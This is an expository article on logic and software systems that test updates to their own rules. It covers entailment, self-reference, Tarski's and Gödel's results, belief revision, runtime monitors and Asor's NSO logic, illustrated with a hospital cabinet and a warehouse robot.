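# Systems whose rules govern their own updates: entailment checks, self-reference and Löb's theorem

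## Specifications, entailment and sentences about themselves

A system governs its own updates when the rules it already follows determine which new rules it will adopt. Examples include a constitution with an amendment clause and a program that inspects each proposed change to its own code before running it. The subject belongs to mathematical logic and to agent foundations, the theoretical study of systems that reason and act, because the decision depends on relations between sentences, namely whether one set of rules guarantees another and whether a set of rules is consistent. Rules about rules also raise an older problem, because they are sentences about sentences, and a language that can express enough about its own sentences can produce contradictions.

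Suppose a hospital keeps medicines in a cabinet with a computer-controlled lock. The controller follows two rules: the cabinet opens only to a nurse's card, and the controller logs every opening. One evening a message proposes adding a rule that between midnight and six the cabinet opens only to two nurses' cards presented together. The next evening another message proposes replacing all the rules with a single rule that the cabinet opens to any staff card and the controller logs nothing. Nobody is available to judge either message, so the controller must accept or refuse each proposal using only its current rules and the proposal's text.

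In *Guarded Successor*, Asor (2024) describes the general form of this case, in which a running program can "reject a software update if it doesn't satisfy certain desired properties" and the program, the update and the properties are all expressed in the same language. He presents his logic as the first to support this.

The controller's rules make up its specification, a set of statements that defines which system behaviours are allowed. Each message proposes an update, which is either a new constraint, such as requiring two cards after midnight, or a replacement for the whole specification, such as accepting any staff card and keeping no log.

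A statement A entails a statement B when B holds in every case in which A holds. "The cabinet opens only to two nurses' cards at once" entails "the cabinet never opens without a nurse's card". The second statement does not entail the first, because it also holds in cases where a single nurse's card opens the cabinet. For the cabinet, a case is a complete history of card readings, openings and log entries. In logic, the cases are models, which are ways of interpreting the language that make each of its sentences true or false. Meadows's *Truth & Paradox* defines a sentence as following from a set of sentences when every model that makes the whole set true also makes that sentence true.

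A set of statements is consistent when at least one case satisfies all of them. "The cabinet opens at noon every day" is consistent with "the cabinet opens only to a nurse's card", because a nurse might present a card at noon every day. If we add "no nurse ever presents a card", no case satisfies all three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* defines consistency in terms of proof instead, so that a system is consistent if it never derives both a statement and its negation. In ordinary first-order logic the two definitions agree.

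A entails B exactly when A together with "not B" is inconsistent, so a test for entailment can also serve as a test for consistency, and vice versa. The controller can check whether a replacement specification preserves the log by searching for a case in which the replacement holds and some opening goes unlogged. With the second message, any opening is such a case.

An inconsistent set of statements entails every statement. Meadows proves this in a few lines. Two statements entail C if every model that makes both true also makes C true, and no model makes both a sentence and its negation true, so there can be no counterexample. An update stating that the cabinet is open all day and shut all day therefore entails that the controller logs every opening, and a controller that checked only for entailment would accept it. The controller must also check consistency. A machine that must respond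 to inputs it does not choose needs realizability, which is a stronger property than consistency.

### How a language names its own sentences

So far, the test could run in a separate program that an engineer maintains outside the rules. But the hospital may want the specification itself to contain the rule "accept only updates that entail that the controller logs every opening". Unlike the other rules, which are about cards and doors, this one is about sentences, so the specification language needs names for sentences, including its own.

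English uses quotation marks to name strings of words. For example, "snow is white", with its quotation marks, names a string of three words. Halbach (2017), in *Truth & Paradox*, builds a formal language that works in a similar way. For every string of symbols, the language has one further symbol that serves as the string's quotation. It also has functions that join two strings, map a string to its quotation, and replace a symbol inside a string with another string.

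Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that arithmetic can refer to its own sentences if each sentence is given a number. Meadows illustrates this with a code that assigns one digit to each of eleven symbols and reads the result in base eleven. The equals sign gets the digit 0 and the numeral 0 gets the digit 1, so the sentence "0 = 0" becomes 101, which is 122 in decimal. The language of arithmetic can express 122 as a long sum of ones, and that sum serves as a name for the sentence. Claims about sentences can then be written as claims about numbers. Meadows explains that any property of symbols that a person could check by a pen-and-paper procedure corresponds to some formula of arithmetic. Such properties include being a well-formed sentence and being the result of putting a given name into a given formula.

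The arithmetic must be strong enough for Gödel's first theorem to apply, but seven basic axioms about counting, addition and multiplication are sufficient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication, is too weak. It is complete (it proves or refutes every sentence in its language) and decidable (a mechanical procedure settles each one). A designer can therefore avoid some of the problems described below by choosing a weaker language.

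Some programming languages offer another route by treating programs as data. In Lisp, which John McCarthy designed in the late 1950s, programs are lists and also operate on lists. The expression (+ 1 2) evaluates to 3, while (quote (+ 1 2)) evaluates to the list (+ 1 2), which another program can take apart, alter and run. A language is homoiconic when its own programs or sentences are among the values it can handle. Calvin Mooers used the word in the 1960s for TRAC, his text-handling language, and it later became a common label for Lisp. In a homoiconic specification language, an update reaches the controller as an input value, much as a card number does.

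### The diagonal lemma

Self-reference is hard to avoid in a language that can name its own sentences. Bolander (2005) points out in *Self-reference and Logic* that a statement about all the sentences of its own language is also about itself. The hospital's rule about updates refers to itself in this way if it also applies to updates of that rule. The diagonal lemma goes much further, showing that self-reference is possible for any property the language can express.

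Write ⌜D⌝ for the name of a sentence D, and let F be a theory with enough arithmetic to describe substitution. The lemma states that for every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that F proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

In words, D is equivalent to the claim that D has property A. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* constructs D as follows.

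1. Take a formula S(x, y, z) which expresses that z is the code of the sentence obtained by inserting the number y into the formula with code x.
2. Given A(x), form a new formula B(x): "there is a y such that S(x, x, y) and A(y)". It holds of a formula's code when inserting that code into the formula itself yields a sentence with property A.
3. B(x) is a formula like any other, so it has a code number. Call it k, insert k into B(x), and call the resulting sentence D.
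4. D is then the claim that inserting k into formula number k yields a sentence with property A. But formula number k is B(x), and inserting k into B(x) yields D. F can carry out this calculation, so F proves that D holds exactly when D has property A.

D does not contain its own code number written out, which in the usual coding schemes would be impossible. It contains a description of a calculation, and the result of the calculation is D's code. The philosopher W. V. Quine found a way to do the same in English without the word "this". Here is a sentence on his pattern:

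> "contains no comma when preceded by its own quotation" contains no comma when preceded by its own quotation.

The phrase in quotation marks, put after its own quotation, gives back the whole sentence, so the sentence is about itself. It is also true and leads to no contradiction. "This sentence has five words" is just as harmless, as is Meadows's example, "this sentence contains 37 characters", which is false. "This sentence is true" is odder because nothing settles whether it is true or false, though neither answer leads to a contradiction. Bolander calls such cases innocuous and those that produce paradox vicious. He holds that self-reference becomes vicious only with negation "or something equivalent". The qualification is needed because "If this sentence is true, then 1 = 0" has no visible "not", yet naive reasoning about it yields a proof that 1 = 0 (Curry's paradox). The proof of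 Löb's theorem uses a conditional of much the same form.

### The liar and Tarski's theorem

The vicious case needs one more ingredient, a formula T(x) that holds of exactly the names of true sentences. Alfred Tarski's condition on such a formula, the T-schema, is that

T(⌜A⌝) ↔ A

for every sentence A. "Snow is white" is true exactly if snow is white. Now apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "not T(x)". The lemma supplies a sentence L, the liar sentence, such that

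L ↔ not T(⌜L⌝).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) derives a contradiction whether or not T(⌜L⌝) holds. If T(⌜L⌝) holds, the T-schema gives L, which is equivalent to "not T(⌜L⌝)". If T(⌜L⌝) does not hold, L follows by the same equivalence, and the T-schema then gives T(⌜L⌝). Each case therefore leads to both T(⌜L⌝) and its negation.

The argument refutes the assumption that the language had such a formula T(x), not arithmetic itself. The result is Tarski's undefinability theorem: no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic. Adding T to the language as a new primitive symbol does not help, because the lemma also applies to the enlarged language. As Bolander puts it, standard arithmetic together with the T-schema is inconsistent, although the T-schema alone is consistent. Arithmetic cannot define a single truth predicate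 for all its sentences, but it can define truth for those up to any fixed complexity of "for all" and "there is", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* notes.

The derivation rests on several premises, and logicians have tried giving up each of them.

1. The names of sentences give access to their symbols, so that the language can express substitution. Asor abandons this in his logic NSO, where sentences are values but the language has no means of inspecting how they are spelled.
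2. The truth predicate applies to every sentence of the language, including sentences that contain it. Tarski himself proposed a hierarchy of languages in which each has a truth predicate only for the one below. Meadows points out how strange the bottom level looks: its predicate holds of "0 = 0" but not of the sentence that "0 = 0" is true.
3. The T-schema runs in both directions. Hannes Leitgeb has a system, which Meadows cites, that keeps the step from "A is true" to A and drops the step back.
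4. The T-schema holds even for sentences in which "true" stands under a negation. Donald Perlis and Solomon Feferman showed independently that, without those sentences, the schema is safe to add to any consistent theory, and much innocuous self-reference survives.
5. The logic is classical: every sentence either holds or fails, and a contradiction entails everything. Saul Kripke's theory of truth leaves the liar sentence without a truth value, and Graham Priest accepts the contradiction but blocks the inference from it to everything else. Kripke's solution has an awkward cost, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the liar discusses at length: his language cannot truly state that the liar sentence is not true.

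Tarski's theorem does not stop a system from stating its own update test, mainly because the test need not mention truth. Whether a sentence has a proof from given axioms is a question about finite strings of symbols, and Gödel wrote a formula of arithmetic that expresses it. The diagonal lemma then supplies a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. No contradiction follows, because provability does not satisfy the T-schema. Bolander uses this to derive Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, assuming a slightly strengthened form of consistency. If arithmetic could prove or refute every sentence, "provable" would satisfy the schema and the liar paradox would follow, so arithmetic must leave some sentences neither proved nor refuted. A controller that accepts updates based on proofs can thus state its own test, while one that required truth in general could not. However, in a language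 this strong, some questions about updates will have no proof either way.

Bolander also considers a system that stores its beliefs as sentences, some of them about its own beliefs. If it believes, of every sentence, that it believes that sentence exactly when the sentence holds, then its beliefs contain the T-schema with "believed" in place of "true". Whether its beliefs are consistent then depends on what else it believes, and learning a harmless fact from outside could make them inconsistent. He concludes that such a system apparently cannot acquire and keep the belief that its introspection is correct. That conclusion is too strong as it stands, since it assumes the schema for every sentence, and the restriction that Perlis and Feferman studied would remove the contradiction. Even so, the hospital cannot simply add "and the controller's judgements about its own rules are right" to the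 specification and expect no consequences.

The designer of such a controller must decide how it tests an update against the current rules, and how to keep that test well defined when the rules and updates can refer to themselves and to each other. A further question is what passing the test guarantees about the updated system.

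## Testing a proposed update against the current specification

Let S be the current specification, U a proposed update and P a protected property, meaning a statement that every accepted version of the specification must entail. The candidate specification N is "S and U" if U adds a constraint, or U alone if U replaces S. Before adopting N, the controller needs to answer four questions.

1. Does S already entail U? If so, adding U changes nothing.
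2. Is N consistent? For a new constraint, this amounts to whether S is consistent with U.
3. Does N entail P?
4. Is N realizable, so that the system has a permitted output whatever input arrives?

Consistency and realizability are easy to confuse. Write N(x, y) for the claim that input x together with output y satisfies N. Consistency requires a single satisfying pair:

there is an x and there is a y such that N(x, y).

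Realizability, for a system that receives one input and gives one output, requires a permitted output for every input:

for every x there is a y such that N(x, y).

Consistency and realizability differ in how they treat the input x, because the system chooses its outputs but not its inputs. Every realizable specification is consistent, as long as at least one input is possible, but a consistent specification may permit no output for some inputs. A system that keeps running must also avoid outputs that would leave it with no permitted output later. Asor's Guarded Successor has a decision procedure for whether outputs exist for all inputs at each point in time.

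### Adding a constraint and replacing the specification

Adding a constraint never loses an entailed property. If the specification S entails a property P, then any case that satisfies both S and the update U satisfies S, and so also satisfies P. "S and U" therefore entails P, whatever U is. Logicians call this monotonicity.

A replacement has no such guarantee, because a case can satisfy U without satisfying S. The hospital's second message would have removed the log in this way. Deleting a rule is also a replacement, because the remaining rules replace the full set. A replacement can even remove the update test itself, unless another rule protects it.

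A controller that accepted only additions could skip the third question if its first specification entailed P. However, it could never correct a mistaken rule, and every addition that its specification did not already entail would leave it with fewer permitted behaviours.

A contradictory U also passes the third test, since an inconsistent specification entails every statement. Adding protected properties would not catch the contradiction, so the second question is separate.

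For this reason, Li's *A Logical Framework for Evolution of Specifications* requires every version of a specification to be consistent. Li also says that inconsistency is equivalent to the situation in which "no program can be synthesized from the specification", but the implication holds in only one direction. No program can satisfy an inconsistent specification, but some consistent specifications can't be satisfied by any program either.

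### A robot in a warehouse aisle

In this example, a warehouse robot has two inputs, h and a, and one output, m. h is true when a human is in the aisle, a is true when an alarm is sounding, and m is true when the motor is on. The current specification S and the protected property P are both "if h then not m". The robot receives three proposed constraints and one proposed replacement. The table lists the motor states that each resulting specification permits.

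| Inputs | S | S and "if a then m" | S and "if a and not h then m" | S and "if h and a then not m" | "m" in place of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no human, no alarm | on or off | on or off | on or off | on or off | on |
| no human, alarm | on or off | on | on | on or off | on |
| human, no alarm | off | off | off | off | on |
| human, alarm | off | none | off | off | on |

Someone might propose "if a then m" so that robots drive out of the way during a fire. S does not entail this update, because S allows the motor to stay off when an alarm sounds in an empty aisle. The update is consistent with S, since both are satisfied when the aisle is empty, the alarm is sounding and the motor is running. S with the update added still entails P, as it would after any addition. But when h and a are both true, S requires the motor to be off and the update requires it to be on, a conflict that only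 the realizability test detects.

We can also see the fault in what the candidate entails. "If h then not m" and "if a then m" together entail "h and a are never both true", which is a claim about the inputs alone, so the robot cannot make it true. In general, a specification for a single step is unrealizable exactly when it entails a restriction on the inputs, namely that the input must have a permitted output.

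The update "if a and not h then m" passes every test. It requires the motor only when the aisle is empty, so each row of the table still has at least one permitted output.

"If h and a then not m" is redundant because S already keeps the motor off whenever a human is present, so the controller can discard it. But if it were proposed as a replacement for S, it would fail the third test, because the motor could then run beside a human whenever no alarm was sounding.

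The last proposal replaces S with "m". It is consistent and realizable, because the robot can always turn its motor on, but it fails P in both rows with a human present. A controller that checked only whether it could always comply with its new rules would accept this proposal.

The table also shows a limit on how many additions the robot can accept. S permits six of the eight combinations of h, a and m, and a realizable specification must permit at least four, one for each pair of inputs. Every non-redundant constraint removes at least one combination, so the robot can accept at most two more, and "if a and not h then m" is one of these. Once only four combinations remain, the robot's behaviour is completely determined and any further change requires a replacement. Larger finite systems can accept more additions, but the number is still limited.

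Eight combinations are easy to check by hand, but n Boolean variables give 2ⁿ combinations. Testing consistency is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Every known method for solving it takes exponential time in the worst case. Complexity theorists believe testing single-step realizability is even harder, because it requires an output for every input.

### Belief revision

Rejecting "if a then m" outright also discards its harmless part, which the robot could have obeyed in an empty aisle. A designer may prefer to resolve the conflict by changing the old rules, the new rule or both. Logicians have studied this problem mostly for beliefs. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory, known as AGM after their initials, in 1985.

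AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences that contains everything it entails. K + A is the result of adding a sentence A to K, along with everything that K and A together entail, and removing nothing. K * A is the result of revising K by A, which may involve removing old beliefs.

1. Closure: K * A contains everything it entails.
2. Success: K * A contains A.
3. Inclusion: K * A contains nothing that is not in K + A.
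4. Vacuity: if A is consistent with K, then K * A contains everything in K + A.
5. Consistency: K * A is consistent, unless A is itself contradictory.
6. Extensionality: logically equivalent sentences produce the same revision.

Under two supplementary postulates, revising K by "A and B" gives the same result as revising K by A and then adding B, provided B is consistent with K * A.

The success postulate requires the agent to always accept the new sentence. Suppose the robot treats S as a belief and receives the sentence "h and m", meaning that a human is in the aisle and the motor is running. By success, the revised set contains that sentence, so by consistency it cannot also contain P. Anyone able to send the robot a message could therefore remove its protected property.

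The vacuity postulate causes trouble even when an update doesn't contradict the current specification. According to *Iterated belief revision* (2025), an agent adds new information that is consistent with its current beliefs and changes nothing else. "If a then m" is consistent with S, so AGM adds it unchanged, and the robot has no permitted output when a human and an alarm occur together.

Because "m" is consistent with S, the robot keeps both sentences when it revises by "m", and together they entail "not h". This makes sense for beliefs, since a person who trusts the safety rule and learns that the motor is on can infer that the aisle is empty. It is useless for a specification, because the robot cannot empty the aisle by inferring that it is empty. A specification needs to distinguish sentences about inputs from sentences about outputs, which AGM does not do.

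Several variants, known as non-prioritized revision, drop the success postulate. In screened revision, which Makinson proposed in 1997, the agent has a set of core beliefs that revision cannot remove. If a new sentence is consistent with the core, the agent revises by it while keeping the core. Otherwise, it leaves K unchanged. With P in the core, the robot refuses "h and m" but still accepts "if a then m", which is consistent with P.

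In credibility-limited revision, which Sven Ove Hansson, Eduardo Fermé, John Cantwell and Marcelo Falappa introduced in 2001, the agent has a set C of credible sentences. It revises its belief set K by a sentence A if A is in C, and otherwise leaves K unchanged. If a designer put into C all the constraints that pass the tests for consistency, preservation of P and realizability, the update test for new constraints would be a case of credibility-limited revision.

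The fit is imperfect. One condition that Hansson and his co-authors consider for C is that whenever it contains "A or B", it also contains at least one of the two. This is plausible for beliefs but not for the robot, which must be able to accept "A or B" while refusing both A and B. For example, "the alarm is sounding" fails the robot's realizability test because it permits no output when the alarm is silent, and "the alarm is silent" fails because it permits no output when the alarm is sounding. "The alarm is sounding or silent" passes because it excludes nothing.

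Fermé and Hansson also studied selective revision, in which the agent may accept only part of the new sentence. In the robot's case, the acceptable part of "if a then m" is "if a and not h then m". The theory permits this choice, but the designer must specify how the robot finds it.

### Applying belief revision to software specifications

Li models a specification's history as a sequence of versions, each produced in response to a sentence from the client. If the current version already entails the sentence, the specification stays the same. If the sentence is logically independent of the current version, the next version adds it. If the client rejects something that the current version entails, the next version is a maximal part of the old one that is consistent with the rejection. Li compares the last two changes with expansion and contraction, the AGM operations for adding and removing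 beliefs.

When a client rejects a consequence of the specification, there are often several ways to revise the laws, and logic alone does not determine which to choose. Li's example has the laws A, "if A then B", "if B then C" and "if E then F". The first three entail C, so if the client rejects C, dropping any one of them is enough, and the fourth can stay.

The outcome also depends on how the specification is written. If it consists of the single law "A and B" and the client rejects A, the only maximal part consistent with the rejection is the empty set, so B is lost too. If A and B had been separate laws, B would have survived. Li repairs this by keeping a list of consequences that the client has already confirmed and restoring any that a revision removes.

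Li then proves a convergence theorem. The procedure receives all the true sentences about some fixed problem, one at a time, and each revision keeps the new laws accepted so far. Whatever the first specification was, the consequences of successive versions converge to exactly those truths. Because the theorem assumes that the incoming sentences are all true of the same problem, it is encouraging for a team with a reliable client but offers little assurance for a controller that must judge messages of unknown origin. Li gives an example of a sequence that alternates between A and "not A" and never converges.

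Li shows that finding a maximal consistent part is NP-hard for a finite set of propositional sentences and undecidable for first-order sentences.

In *A theory of change for prioritised resilient and evolvable software systems*, Primiero, Raimondi and Chen use priorities to decide which rule to drop. They represent a system as a finite set of formulas, ordered by what they call functional entrenchment, and define three operations on it. Expansion adds a missing function. Safe contraction removes an unwanted one while losing as little else as possible. Revision with reordering accepts a formula and raises its priority, so later contractions are less likely to remove it.

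One example is a word processor for children. The developers assume it needs a spelling checker and coloured text, but then learn that the customers have only monochrome screens. The developers should drop the colour requirement and keep the spelling checker.

In another example, they write that priorities would let a designer remove "p or q" by dropping only one of two unrelated formulas, p and q. The designer would have to drop both, because either formula alone entails "p or q". The claim is correct for "p and q", where dropping the lower-priority formula is enough.

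Giving P the highest priority would make it the last rule to be removed, but would not make it permanent. Primiero and colleagues show that their operations satisfy the Levi identity, an AGM principle that defines revising by A as removing "not A" and then adding A. The priorities therefore determine which old formulas are removed, not whether the new one is added. A controller that must be able to refuse an update needs a separate test before the revision begins.

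### Pointwise revision

The difficulty with "if a then m" arises at one input row, so it is natural to resolve it there and leave the other rows alone. Asor's draft book *Theories and Applications of Boolean Algebras* contains an operation that does this, called pointwise revision. The definition appears in Formal Philosophy's *TABA, formula by formula* (2026), an unofficial tutorial that lightly normalizes some of the book's notation. With φ for the old specification, ψ for the new one and χ for the result, it is

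χ(x, y) := ψ(x, y) ∧ ( ∃t (φ(x, t) ∧ ψ(x, t)) → φ(x, y) ).

Here x is the input, y is the output, ∧ means "and", and ∃t means "there is an output t such that". The first part requires y to satisfy the new specification. The second part requires y to also satisfy the old one, but only if some output for x satisfies both. In effect, the formula applies the AGM policy separately to each input, keeping both specifications where they are compatible and only the new one where they are not.

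Take φ to be "if h then not m" and ψ to be "if a then m".

1. With no human and no alarm, both specifications permit either motor state, and so does the result.
2. With an alarm in an empty aisle, the old specification permits either state and the new one permits only "on". They share "on", so the result is "on".
3. With a human and no alarm, the old specification permits only "off" and the new one permits either state. They share "off", so the result is "off".
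4. With a human and an alarm, the old specification permits only "off" and the new one only "on". They share nothing, so the second part of the formula imposes no requirement and the result is "on".

The revised robot always has a permitted output, which simple addition could not achieve. But it turns its motor on with a human in the aisle, which violates P. Formal Philosophy is too generous in describing the formula as "a precise model of safe update", because the formula drops the old rule at exactly the inputs where the two rules conflict, and a protective rule may matter most there.

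Swapping φ and ψ gives the old specification priority. The first three rows stay the same and the fourth becomes "off". The result is equivalent to S together with "if a and not h then m", the update that passed all four tests. So merging can produce the acceptable part of the proposal without anyone having to write it.

Giving priority to the whole old specification would make every old rule as hard to change as P. A more selective method uses the extended version of the operation that the tutorial describes. This version follows the new specification at inputs where the new specification permits some output and the old one elsewhere, and it preserves their overlap where one exists. Suppose S is realizable and entails P, and the controller adds P to the update U before revising. Where some output satisfies both U and P, the extended operation permits only such outputs. At any other input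 it falls back on S, which permits some output and entails P. The result is therefore realizable for a single step and entails P, while the update can still override the unprotected parts of S.

For the robot, this method again gives S together with "if a and not h then m". Its drawback, compared with accepting or rejecting the whole update, is that the robot ends up with a specification that neither its designer nor the sender wrote, and the sender may not know that the robot will ignore the alarm when a human is present.

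Pointwise revision can also keep rules that the new specification omits. Replacing S outright with "if h and a then not m" would remove the rule for a human without an alarm. Pointwise revision keeps the old rule in that row because the new specification is compatible with it there.

*Safe infinite-recursive tables in Tau Language* (Formal Philosophy, 2026), a tutorial on a community prototype for Asor's Tau language, also uses the term "pointwise revision", but there it means overwriting a table's entries inside a chosen region and keeping the old entries outside it. This is a different operation because it never tests whether the old and new values are compatible.

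### Changing the properties that a monitor checks

Some software already accepts new properties to check while it runs. In runtime verification, a separate program called a monitor observes a system and reports at each step whether the system's behaviour satisfies a property. *DynSRV* (Kristensen, Wright and colleagues) presents a monitoring language in which the property can change without a restart. Restarting would lose the monitor's record of the past, such as the time since a robot's last maintenance. In DynSRV, properties arrive as values on an input stream, a sequence with one value per time step. The construct `defer` accepts one new property during a run, and `dynamic` accepts any number.

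DynSRV accepts any property that is a syntactically valid expression over the monitor's existing streams. It does not test the property for consistency, entailment or realizability before accepting it. In the most permissive design pattern, which Kristensen and colleagues call Open Property, the monitor's verdict is the value of the latest property, and the sender is responsible for making that property safe and valid.

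Other patterns limit what a new property can do. The Strengthen pattern joins it to the old requirement with "and", so the old requirement stays in force. The Weaken pattern joins it with "or", which lets a robot accept a task in an emergency even when its battery is at or below 30 percent. Weaken imposes only a slight limit, because a sender who supplies the constant "true" as the new property cancels the battery requirement.

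The Refinement pattern comes closest to an entailment test. It is meant for a new property b that should imply the old one, c, and its verdict is true when both b and "if b then c" are true. However, the monitor evaluates "if b then c" only on the values it observes at each step, while entailment covers every possible case. Suppose the old property requires a battery level above 30 and the new one requires a level above 20. An entailment test would reject the new property immediately, because a level of 25 satisfies it but violates the old one. The monitor reports no problem at a level of 50, and it detects the fault only if it observes a level above 20 but no higher than 30.

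The verdict in this pattern is stricter than it looks, because "b and (if b then c)" is logically equivalent to "b and c", so the monitor still enforces the old requirement at every step. Like Strengthen, the pattern adds a constraint, so it has the same weakness. If the warehouse robot's monitor combined "if h then not m" with "if a then m", it would report a violation whenever a human and an alarm occurred together, whatever the motor did, and nobody would learn of the conflict until then.

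A new property may also refer to past values that the monitor has discarded, since a monitor saves space by keeping only the values its current properties need. Under the memory strategy that Kristensen and colleagues implement, a property that looks back ten steps may have no value until ten steps after it is added.

Kristensen and colleagues discuss an earlier system by Carwehl and colleagues that permits only predefined kinds of change, such as altering a time limit, because its designers consider arbitrary changes undesirable. Kristensen and colleagues prefer to allow any valid expression and rely on design patterns for control. This is easier to defend for a monitor than for a controller, because a bad specification can make a controller start a motor, while a bad property makes a monitor give wrong verdicts, which is serious but less so.

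*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026), which concerns revisions proposed by AI, assigns responsibility differently from Open Property. A component called the proposer reads the events so far and generates candidate specifications. A second component, the governor, preserves the protected parts by using a fixed relation, which does not depend on data, to determine which revisions are admissible. A revision also cannot change the meaning of an obligation the system has already incurred, so a robot that promised under its old rules to clear an aisle within a minute still has to do so after an update.

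## A language whose values include its own sentences

To run its own update test, a controller needs a language that can express "this sentence entails that one". Arithmetic can do this by giving each sentence a number, but then some questions about updates can't be settled by proof. Asor proposes a much less expressive language, Nullary Second Order logic (NSO), which treats sentences as elements of a Boolean algebra. NSO can combine and compare these elements but has no access to the sentences' text. With a suitable starting logic, an algorithm can answer every question that NSO can express.

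### Boolean algebras of sentences

A Boolean algebra is a set with two special elements, 0 and 1, and three operations: x ∩ y, x ∪ y and the complement x'. The operations ∩ and ∪ are commutative and associative, and each distributes over the other. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mathematics of Boolean Algebra* adds four more laws, which in this notation are

x ∪ (x ∩ y) = x, x ∩ (x ∪ y) = x, x ∪ x' = 1, x ∩ x' = 0.

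The eight subsets of {red, amber, green} form a small Boolean algebra. Here 0 is the empty set, 1 is the whole set, ∩ is intersection, ∪ is union, and x' is the complement of x, so {red, amber}' is {green}. Every Boolean algebra has an order, in which x ≤ y means that x ∩ y' = 0. For sets, this says that nothing in x lies outside y, so x is a subset of y.

Sentences form a Boolean algebra too, if we count logically equivalent sentences as one element. This algebra is called the Lindenbaum–Tarski algebra of the logic. In it, ∩ is "and", ∪ is "or" and the complement is "not". All contradictions make up the element 0, and all valid sentences, which hold in every case, make up the element 1.

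A logic with a single sentence symbol p has infinitely many sentences, including "p", "p and p" and "not not p", but its algebra has only four elements: 0, p, p' and 1. The warehouse robot's three symbols h, a and m have eight combinations of truth values. A sentence is determined, up to equivalence, by the combinations in which it holds, so the robot's algebra has 2⁸ = 256 elements. "If h then not m" and "if m then not h" are the same element because they hold in the same six combinations.

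Questions about logic become equations in this algebra. A sentence A is inconsistent exactly when

A = 0.

A entails B exactly when "A and not B" is inconsistent, so entailment is the equation

A ∩ B' = 0.

As before, S is the current specification and N is the candidate. S already entails an update U when S ∩ U' = 0. N is consistent when N ≠ 0, and it entails the protected property P when N ∩ P' = 0. Realizability cannot be expressed by an equation like these, because the algebra does not distinguish input symbols from output symbols.

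### Atoms and atomless algebras

An atom is a nonzero element with no other nonzero element below it. In the robot's algebra, the atoms are the eight complete descriptions, such as "h and a and not m". Adding another sentence of the language to one of these descriptions gives either an equivalent sentence or a contradiction, so each atom is a single sentence that settles every question in its language. *Weak Godel's incompleteness property for some decidable versions of first order logic* (2015) notes that, in general, the atoms in an algebra of sentences correspond to complete theories with finitely many axioms.

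In an atomless Boolean algebra, every nonzero element has a smaller nonzero element. One example consists of finite unions of intervals between 0 and 1 with rational endpoints, where each interval includes its left endpoint but not its right one. This algebra is atomless because we can always cut an interval in half. A logic with infinitely many symbols p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on also has an atomless algebra of sentences. Any consistent sentence A has finite length, so it leaves out some symbol q, and "A and q" is stronger than A but still consistent.

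Asor states without proof that any logic with infinitely many constant, relation or function symbols has an atomless algebra. This is too broad. In first-order logic with equality, infinitely many constants and no other symbols, the sentence "there is exactly one object" is an atom, because every constant must name that object and so the truth of every other sentence is fixed. The claim holds for infinitely many relation symbols, and the exception does not affect NSO, whose constants range over an algebra with more than one element.

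NSO depends on Alfred Tarski's theorem that all atomless Boolean algebras satisfy the same first-order sentences, which are built from 0, 1, the three operations and equality, using "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is". *Boolean algebras* (Jeřábek, 2026) states the theorem as follows: the theory of nontrivial atomless Boolean algebras is complete. "Nontrivial" excludes the algebra in which 0 = 1. The paper adds that the theory has only one countable model, so any two countable atomless algebras have the same structure, even if one consists of intervals and the other of sentences about hospital cabinets.

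### Constructing NSO

The construction starts with an ordinary logic and ends with a language that can refer to its own sentences.

1. Choose a base logic L whose sentences form an atomless Boolean algebra, such as the logic with infinitely many symbols described above.
2. Take the first-order language of Boolean algebras and let its variables range over the algebra of L. Every sentence of L becomes a constant, which names an element of that algebra. The new language can now express that a sentence A of L is consistent, by writing {A} ≠ 0, but it cannot assert A itself. At this stage it describes L and not its own sentences.
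3. Add infinitely many uninterpreted constants c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, which have no fixed value. Without them, every sentence of the new language would be simply true or false, and its own Lindenbaum–Tarski algebra would contain only 0 and 1. The sentence "c₁ = 0" holds for some values of c₁ and fails for others, so it lies strictly between 0 and 1. The algebra is now atomless, because any consistent sentence leaves out some constant c, and adding "c = 0" makes the sentence stronger but keeps it consistent.
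4. Admit the new language's own sentences as constants by writing them in curly brackets. "{c₁ = 0} ≠ 0" is then a sentence about the sentence "c₁ = 0", and it can appear inside another pair of brackets.

The fourth step looks circular. A phrase such as "for every x" now ranges over all the sentences of NSO, including the sentence that contains the phrase. We seem to need the whole algebra to know whether that sentence is true, but the algebra depends on which sentences are equivalent, and hence on their meanings.

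Tarski's theorem removes the circularity, because a sentence with no brackets and no uninterpreted constants has the same truth value in every atomless algebra. The third step guarantees that the algebra of NSO will be atomless, so we can evaluate such a sentence before knowing which elements that algebra contains.

If a sentence contains brackets, its truth depends only on which combinations of the bracketed sentences equal 0. Checking whether a combination equals 0 means checking the consistency of sentences with fewer levels of brackets, so the procedure starts at the innermost brackets and works outwards. A sentence with uninterpreted constants is consistent if some choice of values for them makes it true.

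IDNI's *tau-lang*, the documentation for Asor's company's implementation of the Tau language, contains a nested constant that shows the order of evaluation. In the notation used here, it is

{ { there are x, y and z such that (x ∩ y) ∪ z = 0 } = 0 }.

The innermost sentence is true, because x, y and z can all be 0. Its bracket therefore equals 1. The next sentence out is "1 = 0", which is false, so the outer bracket equals 0.

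Asor claims that NSO over a base logic L is decidable if and only if L is decidable. If NSO is decidable, then so is L, because a procedure for NSO could determine whether {A} = 0 for any sentence A of L, and so decide consistency in L. The converse uses the procedure just described, which needs a way to test consistency in L when it reaches the base sentences. An atomless algebra alone is not enough for decidability, because the sentences of arithmetic, counted up to provable equivalence, also form one, and no algorithm can determine which of them equal 0.

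### The update test as an equation

Let u be a variable whose value is a proposed replacement for the specification. The controller accepts u if

u ∩ {P}' = 0 and u ≠ 0.

The equation u ∩ {P}' = 0 means that u entails P, since there is no case in which u holds and P fails. The condition u ≠ 0 excludes contradictions, which satisfy the equation because 0 ∩ {P}' = 0. This formula directly translates the update test that Asor describes in words.

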